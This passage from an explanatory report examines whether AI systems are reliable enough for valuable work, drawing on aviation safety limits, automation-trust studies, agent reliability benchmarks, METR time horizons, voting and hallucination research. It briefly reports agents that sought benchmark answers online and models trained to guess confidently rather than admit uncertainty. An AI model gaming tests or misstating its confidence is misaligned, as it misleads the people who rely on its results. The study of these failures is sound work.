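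| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before. The threshold formula would give the same pattern if each kind of failure were 100 times as harmful as the previous one. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA sets no limit for failures that do not affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen.

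The figure of one in a billion comes from rough estimates that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They thought severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours. Assuming that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures, they divided that limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion flight hours for each. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed to meet it have been acceptably safe in service.

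No single component has to be that reliable. If two independent components each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But the calculation is wrong if one fire can destroy both, so engineers have to look for shared causes of failure. The FAA also generally rejects designs in which one failure could cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability is low enough.

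Aviation equipment must meet extremely strict limits, but the guidance gives no error rate for pilots because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one. Instead, manufacturers have to show that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time.

Factories, railways and chemical plants use more varied limits. Many follow IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic safety systems. It applies to safety functions, such as opening a valve before a pressure vessel bursts. IEC (2022) describes four safety integrity levels (SILs), based on how much a function reduces risk. For example, a function that reduces a risk 80-fold fails about once every 80 times it is needed. PR electronics, an industrial instrument maker, lists the corresponding hourly failure limits for functions that operate often or continuously.

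| Level | Chance of failure when needed, for rarely used functions | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, for functions in frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

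The IEC gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that reduces the risk 80-fold would cut this to one death in 800 years. The function works 98.75% of the time, slightly less than two nines (99%), yet it is clearly worth having where lives are at stake.

A function that is about 99% reliable, failing once in 80 attempts, can still be useful for important work if it is needed only once in ten years. If it had to act 200 times a day, the same failure rate would mean two or three failures a day. An AI system that only raises an extra warning about a rare danger may therefore be useful at 99% reliability, while one that makes every decision itself may be dangerous.

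The standard also shows why such numbers are hard to apply to AI. In the 1970s, engineers worried mainly about random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. More complex equipment also fails systematically, because somebody wrote a bad specification or made a mistake in the software. HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% of them mainly to the specification. More than 60% of the failures were built in before the equipment entered service.

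According to the software company itemis, the numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, because systematic faults cannot be assigned a meaningful probability. For software, the standard requires stricter development and checking methods at each higher level.

An AI model's errors are closer to systematic faults, since the model does not wear out. Engineers normally control such faults by specifying exactly what a system must do and checking the design against that specification. They can do this for a valve that must open within two seconds, but a request to summarise a contract has no equally exact specification. A developer could run thousands of tests on an AI model and still lack much of the evidence that safety engineers usually rely on.

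### Why low error rates are hard to prove

Testing alone can establish only modest levels of reliability. By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester needs about 3*n* tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in *n* tasks.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons. Under the rule, if a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

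The hypothetical office described earlier, which handles 200 tasks a day, would need 30,000 tasks, or 150 working days, to show four nines (99.99%) of reliability. Someone would have to check every result, which would cost 300,000 at 10 per check. One failure during the test would raise the number of tasks needed to about 47,000. If the developer replaced the model halfway through, the office would, strictly speaking, have to start again. To show that a system meets aviation's limit of one in a billion, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly ten hours a day for more than 800 years.

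The research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). RAND calculated that American drivers had caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three implies that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate was no higher.

Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the RAND report, puts the distance needed at 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Susan Paddock, who co-wrote the report, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions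 about safety.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 44. Chance alone typically changes such a count by six or seven, so the difference of 11 is barely large enough to be convincing. The paper criticises this estimate, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using a statistical distribution that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

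A different objection is that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argued that developers already have reasons for confidence in a car before they put it on the road. He thought the useful question was how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Suppose, for example, that engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is 0.1 per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it is 2. If the cars then drive 50 million miles without a death, which is less than a fifth of RAND's distance, the engineers can be about 96% sure that the lower rate is correct. But this result depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from evidence about how the car works. Developers of language models usually have much less evidence of this kind.

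The rule of three can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism builds up when people combine several risks. If a system has ten independent parts and each has passed 300 tests without a failure, the rule gives each part a maximum failure rate of 1%, and adding these gives about 10% for the whole system. But it is very unlikely that all ten parts fail at the maximum rate. Treating the results as 300 tests of the whole system gives a limit of 1%.

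Despite these difficulties, people need not wait for proof. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argued that driverless cars in widespread use would drive more miles and improve faster. If they were already slightly safer than human drivers, waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. The argument is strongest when there is evidence that a system is better than the people it replaces. For driverless cars, this evidence had to come mainly from real traffic, where the driverless-taxi company Waymo has since driven well over 100 million miles. A hospital or bank could collect similar evidence by having a system make recommendations for several months while staff continued to make the decisions.

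### How people use systems that make mistakes

Staff may trust a system too much or too little even when the business knows its error rate. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, 2007) combined the results of about twenty studies in which people did a task with help from automatic alerts that were sometimes wrong. More reliable alerts helped more. The benefit disappeared at about 70% reliability, and below that people did worse than they would have without alerts.

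The 70% threshold measures something different from aviation's limits, which sound much stricter. The alerts supplemented a person's own judgement, so the person could correct some of the errors. They also dealt with simple questions, such as whether a fault was present. Guessing can be right half the time on such questions, so 70% reliability is not much better than a coin toss. A system that writes 70% of legal contracts correctly has a much harder task, but its errors may also be far more expensive. The 70% figure therefore cannot be a general standard for language models.

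*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of traffic warnings in cockpits, puts the threshold nearer 75%. It also notes that people may keep relying on an alert less reliable than that, even when they would do better to ignore it. People seem to adjust their trust in the right direction but not by enough. With very reliable alerts, they do better than they would alone but worse than if they always followed the alert.

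Seeing a system make a mistake can lead people to give up on it, even when it is still better than they are. In some of the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people could earn money by accurately predicting how well business students would perform. They had to choose whether to rely on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

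In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. So people do not dislike algorithms in general. This is compatible with the finding that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail, since Logg's participants usually had not seen that happen.

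In medicine, trusting a program too much can lead clinicians to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Charles Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested two diagnostic programs, one of them descended from INTERNIST-I. In 6% of cases, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision after receiving wrong advice. The programs still helped overall, raising the share of cases in which clinicians listed the correct diagnosis from about 40% to 45%.

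Language models may make this problem worse because their wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and real advice would seldom be wrong half the time. But the trial shows that training in AI does not reliably protect doctors from bad advice.

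Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found a similar effect outside medicine, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, an assistant that was right more than about three eighths of the time would improve the average score, even though people would still miss some puzzles they would have solved by themselves.

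Having a person approve every AI decision is not necessarily a good safeguard for a business. The business could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the work and counting how many they catch.

Customers who have not noticed a system's errors may keep paying for it even when it costs them more than it is worth. After a highly visible failure, others may stop using it even though it still helps them. Demand could therefore fall much faster than reliability changes.

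### Work that depends on every step

The threshold formula treats each task separately, but most valuable products require many tasks. Michael Kremer described an extreme case in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version of Kremer's model, a product is worth *B* if every step goes well and nothing if any step fails. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the chances that each step succeeds, the expected value is

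*B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

When every step of a task must succeed, the chances of success multiply, as they do for the subtasks of driving. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each done by a person who succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the product is worth 1 million when every step succeeds and nothing otherwise, its expected value is about 990,000. Replacing one of these people with an AI system that succeeds 99% of the time reduces this by about 8,900, so the change is only worthwhile if it saves more than that in wages. For a product worth 10,000, it would only have to save more than about 89.

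This is the best theoretical support for Eden's claim about value. The same system can be a bargain when the product is cheap and far too unreliable when the product is expensive, even if it performs an identical step in both. Kremer also showed that companies with valuable products have the strongest reason to hire the most reliable workers and have them work together. An AI system would therefore compete with the most reliable people where the most money is at stake.

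In the model, however, nobody can repair a bad step. If a reviewer catches 90% of the AI system's errors and has those steps repeated, only about 0.1% of the finished steps are faulty, which matches the person's error rate. The review must then cost less than the company saves in wages. Unlike a shuttle with a bad seal, many products also lose only part of their value when something goes wrong. For example, a report with a bad chart is still useful.

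Companies do not have to automate every step either. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several steps. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. A company can therefore gain by using AI only for the steps it does well, and the worker's remaining steps may become more valuable.

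Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may adopt automation in sudden jumps, even if the machines improve smoothly, because it can be worthwhile to automate several steps together but not one at a time. Low revenue could therefore mean that AI will never be reliable enough for customers' work, or that one or two steps are still keeping them from automating the rest.

The threshold formula makes Eden's claim more precise. A system that is 99% correct is worth using without review if an error costs less than 99 times the value of a correct result. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors and costs a fifth of the value of a correct result, the limit rises to about 790 times that value. Both limits would be lower if a business could hire a more accurate person at a reasonable price. For Eden to be right, most of the economy's value must lie in tasks where errors cost more than these limits, or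 in tasks that nobody can check cheaply. Copying drug doses probably qualifies, because each copy is worth very little and an error can kill. Much programming does not, because tests can catch many errors before customers use the software.

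## Do errors fall as models become more capable?

Eden's argument depends on errors in valuable work staying too frequent even as AI systems improve. Grunewald expects later systems to make fewer errors on any given task. Tests of how often systems fail mostly support Grunewald. But some of the most accurate systems are still poor at indicating which of their answers are wrong, and a business needs that information to check the answers cheaply.

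### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues did the most detailed test of this kind, on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps, such as searching the web and reading a spreadsheet. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer, handles their requests, and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

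The table shows how the researchers tested the four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Test |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Run every task five times under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions in five ways, change the format of the data, and make tools fail at random |
| Predictability | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Have another model search the record for broken rules and rate the harm |

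The rewordings imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The injected faults included timeouts and server errors, and each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering one.

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers looked at the share *p* of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task. Its score for the task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible score. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little unless the agent's accuracy is also reported.

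Measuring consistency over five runs also makes agents look a little more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would get an average score of 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly. An early version of the study made agents look less consistent than they are, because its formula gave a zero to every task on which the five runs did not all succeed or all fail. *New Paper*, a post in the researchers' newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reported consistency of only 30% to 75% using that formula. The researchers have since corrected it.

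Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks. The table compares the least accurate of the 15 agents with the most accurate.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
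| Tasks without a broken rule | 67% | 99% |

Calibration is high when an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave higher confidence to a task it completed than to one it failed, and it would be 0.5 if the agent stated its confidence at random.

The error rate in the table falls from 83% to 20%, and the agents also became much better at following rules. The most common remaining violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The two agents are almost equally consistent, but a customer would find the strong one more dependable. The strong agent mostly succeeded every time, while the weak agent probably scored 0.80 mainly because it failed at the same tasks every time.

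The discrimination score is more troubling. An agent that gives every task 80% confidence and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The most accurate agent's confidence was almost as unhelpful. It scored 0.54, hardly better than chance at separating successes from failures. The best score among the 15 was 0.75. An office that hoped to save money by reviewing only the invoices the agent was least sure about would gain little from the most accurate agent.

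Progress was uneven between two OpenAI models released four months apart. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the December 2025 model completed 60.3% of the tasks, with a calibration of 0.73 and a discrimination of 0.57. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, completed 79.5%, with a calibration of 0.89 and a discrimination of 0.72, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829.

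GAIA was harder for GPT-5.5. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61, compared with a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench. The consistency figures also include how much the agent's steps and costs vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how structured the tasks are. An airline agent has a short list of permitted actions, so a slight misreading of the request may do no harm. On the open web, the same misreading can lead to a different search, different pages and a different answer.

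The agents coped well when tools failed, usually by trying again, but several did worse when someone merely reworded the question. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

These results come from only two benchmarks, each run with a single scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools). The τ-bench results also cover only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. With so few tasks, small differences mean little. If one task went from three successes in five attempts to five, average consistency would rise by 0.037, which is more than the whole gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. On GAIA, the researchers had to stop agents from finding the answers in a file or on websites that hosted them.

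Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be consistent and could safely give every answer with full confidence. But current models are far from perfect, and two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. The researchers expect this to continue because people keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

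This last point is weaker as a forecast about business, because work such as processing invoices doesn't get harder when benchmarks do. If models keep improving at a fixed task, their accuracy may get so close to 100% that the remaining inconsistency no longer matters, as Grunewald predicts. The reply is stronger for companies that keep giving AI harder work as soon as it can do some of it.

### How errors add up over long tasks

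Errors compound when an agent must get every step right, as they do across the subtasks of driving. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. At 99.9% accuracy, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 37%, so each tenfold cut in the error rate lets it complete a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

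The research organisation METR measures how AI agents cope with longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced its time horizon, which is the length of task, in time needed by a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues gave models about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204 days. But the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the researchers had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

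The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that would fill the gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It produces the same curve as radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

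*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

If the length of a task doubles, the chance of success is squared. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The table applies this formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
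|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute 23 seconds |

A model that completes half of all two-day tasks would thus reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about a quarter of an hour. If time horizons double every seven months, models would reach 99% on tasks of a given length nearly four years after they reach 50%, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take about two more years. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, each further nine would take about 14 months.

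METR's figures allow a rough test of Ord's model, because the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon on Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At most 0.19 | At least 5 hours 9 minutes |

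All three models do worse at the 80% level than a constant hazard predicts, and Opus 4.5 does much worse. Anyone who judged these models by their 50% horizons would overestimate their reliability on shorter tasks. But the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold in a little over a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, so the models were failing less and less often on software tasks of a fixed length.

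The individual figures are imprecise. METR has few very long tasks, and in May 2026 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 3-hour figure for Mythos Preview is well within the tasks' range, so it is probably more reliable than the 16-hour one. METR also revised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 320 minutes in January 2026, and a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In June, METR tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider the resulting time horizon robust.

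The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can score all of them, and the agent doesn't have to work with anyone else. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information nobody pointed them to. Office work often has both problems.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

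*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*).

The scale *λ* measures the length of task an agent can manage, and *k* describes how the hazard, or risk of failure, changes with length. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a larger *λ* but a similar *k*.

With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to METR's figures. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that is less than a minute, compared with 14 minutes under a constant hazard. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons, which much useful work would require, are "deeply uncertain". The published data therefore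 cannot show how long a task these models could complete with 99% reliability, and Eden's argument is about reliability of 99% and above.

### Do agents fail at random or on particular tasks?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks can produce a curve of the same shape as METR's. METR's curve therefore cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, which is what Hamilton's result seems to mean.

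Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a 10% risk. An agent will complete about 39% of the 30-minute tasks. If every task carried the same risk, it would complete 39% squared, or 15%, of the 60-minute tasks. It actually completes 27%, because nearly all its successes come from the easier half. The agent appears to become more reliable in the second half-hour, although its risk per minute on each task never changed.

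Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. Zhao cites an estimate that this would have happened in only about 60% of the sets if the runs had been independent. Agents' failures therefore seem to be much more concentrated in particular tasks than they would be by chance.

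Zhao also tried to estimate how the risk changes within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that these data can't test, such as that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. An experiment that varied the length of the same task would be more convincing.

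Akshit Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Accuracy fell as the series went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it, so their error rate did not have to rise as they worked for longer.

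Other tests show a different pattern from METR's. On TaxBench, the best model's success rate fell from about 78% on one attempt to 29% when all five attempts had to be right. If the model had a 78% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, it would also get all five right 29% of the time (0.78⁵), so its failures on tax questions look almost completely random.

A company can learn to avoid failures that always occur on the same kind of task, but asking the system again won't fix them. If failures are random, a second attempt may well succeed.

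### Correcting mistakes

The 37% chance of completing 100 steps assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance rises to 90%. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a later model, and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

Agents correct mistakes best when something outside the model reveals them. If a program crashes, for example, the agent can use the error message to find the fault. But when an agent copies a wrong figure into a report, no error message appears, so it has to recognise the mistake by itself. The low discrimination scores suggest that many agents are poor at this.

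An agent that reviews its own work without new information may make it worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for problems in its answers to school mathematics questions and improve them. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong ones to right. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones that reason at length often catch their own mistakes. But the result shows why another check by the same model does not necessarily improve an answer.

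### Taking a vote

Another method is to run a system several times and accept the most common answer. If each run is right 90% of the time and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. If the TaxBench failures really are independent, a majority of five would raise accuracy from 78% to about 93%, provided a computer could check whether two tax answers agreed.

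Voting doesn't correct errors that the runs share. Suppose a system has the same 10% error rate, but it gets 8% of tasks wrong every time and makes random errors on the rest. A vote of five runs removes almost all the random errors and none of the others, so the error rate falls only to about 8%, and a vote of a hundred would do no better. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that shared errors are common on software tasks. If each run is right less than half the time and the wrong answers agree, voting raises the error rate, because the majority will usually be wrong.

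Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake, as they reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

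The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, so earlier conversation could not confuse the model. They repeated the request until the model had given one move three more times than any other. They threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

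If a model chooses the right move with probability *p*, and the alternative is a single wrong move, the chance that the right one gets *k* votes ahead first is

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If a model is 99.8% accurate on each move and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance of a wrong decision is about 8 in a billion. The risk of any mistake over a million moves is less than 1%. Without voting, the same model would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average. So a company doesn't necessarily need a better model to get more nines, which is evidence against Eden's view that the last nines depend on more computing power.

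The puzzle was unusually suitable for this method, though. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and a few lines of ordinary code could have solved it. Few people could divide a contract or a medical diagnosis into a million tiny decisions, each with a known rule. If they divided it badly, every step could be correct and the result still wrong. The method also depends on errors being mostly random. If the model had preferred the wrong move in even one position, that move would probably have won the vote.

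### Tests and proofs

A reliable check is more powerful than a vote because the system needs to be right only once. If a program for finding proofs succeeds on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. A proof checker, a program that verifies every line of a formal proof, can then pick out any correct proof. Software tests do something similar for programming.

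A check can only catch errors in what it covers. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to make sure the statement means what they intended. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to test.

When a task is hard, many of the answers that pass a test can be wrong even if the test rarely accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If a system is right on 10% of its attempts, about 15% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right on only 1%, about two thirds are wrong. Making many attempts and keeping whatever passes is therefore safest when the system is fairly good at the task or the test is nearly perfect.

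Good tests are hard to write, even for specialists. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave the 24 faulty tasks out of τ-bench because of flaws such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Other researchers had used those tasks to judge AI systems for some time. Much important work has no answer key. Nobody can run a test on business advice, for example, and its results may take years to appear and have several causes.

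### Why models state falsehoods confidently

A fluent false statement is hard to catch with any of these methods because it produces no error message and may recur in every run. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such statements are a predictable result of how developers train and score models.

The first cause is the training text. A model learns to produce likely sentences. It can learn spelling almost perfectly because the same patterns repeat, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. If the text mentions a birthday only once, the model has little to distinguish it from the other 364 dates. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model at this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

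A model could still decline to answer. The second cause is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess, like students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

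Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At 90%, that is nine points, so a model that is less than 90% sure does better by declining to answer.

OpenAI published an example along with the paper, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

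| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but the newer model made about a third as many errors. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 on 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The newer model avoided many false statements by declining to answer, but the answers it did give were still untrustworthy because more of them were wrong than right.

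Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a similar penalty in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, got more questions right than any earlier model, about 53%, but its hallucination rate was 88%. It rarely declined to answer, so it got about 41% of all the questions wrong. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis found that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower, with almost the same share of right answers.

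These percentages do not measure how often people encounter false statements in ordinary use. Both tests consist of difficult questions that models have to answer from memory, while many products let the model search the web or read the relevant document first. The tests are better evidence of how much a developer can reduce errors. Google and OpenAI each released a model that gave far fewer wrong answers than the one before it, but not noticeably more correct answers. This counts against the idea that errors will fall only as fast as computing power grows.

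Declining to answer leaves the work undone, but that can be much cheaper than a mistake. In the invoice example, a person charges 30 to process an invoice that the system declines, while an uncaught error costs 1,000.

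## What happened where AI was given important work

Organisations have now used AI for work in which a mistake can injure someone, lose a lawsuit or destroy a company's records. Their experience shows whether people keep using a system after it has made serious mistakes, which benchmarks cannot show. The table compares six kinds of work.

| Work | Cost of an error | How easily people catch it | Use so far |
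|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Injury or death | Usually too late to prevent a crash | Growing on city streets, suspended on freeways |
| Reading mammograms | A missed cancer | A radiologist looks at every image, but a miss may stay hidden for years | Growing, with human review |
| Court filings | A fine or a lost case | Anyone with a legal database can check a citation in minutes | Growing |
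| Programming | Small before release, sometimes large afterwards | Tests and review catch many errors | Growing fast |
| Freelance projects | A rejected project | The client sees most faults | Very limited in early 2026 |
| Business agents | Varies widely | Depends on who approves each action | Growing, mostly on short tasks |

The best-known examples from these fields are failures, and they are not a representative sample. Newspapers report on lawyers who cite invented court cases, but their coverage leaves out the invented cases that lawyers delete before filing and the errors that nobody notices. Calculating an error rate also requires a count of the attempts. Among these fields, driverless taxis have the best count because one company publishes its mileage.

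### Driverless cars

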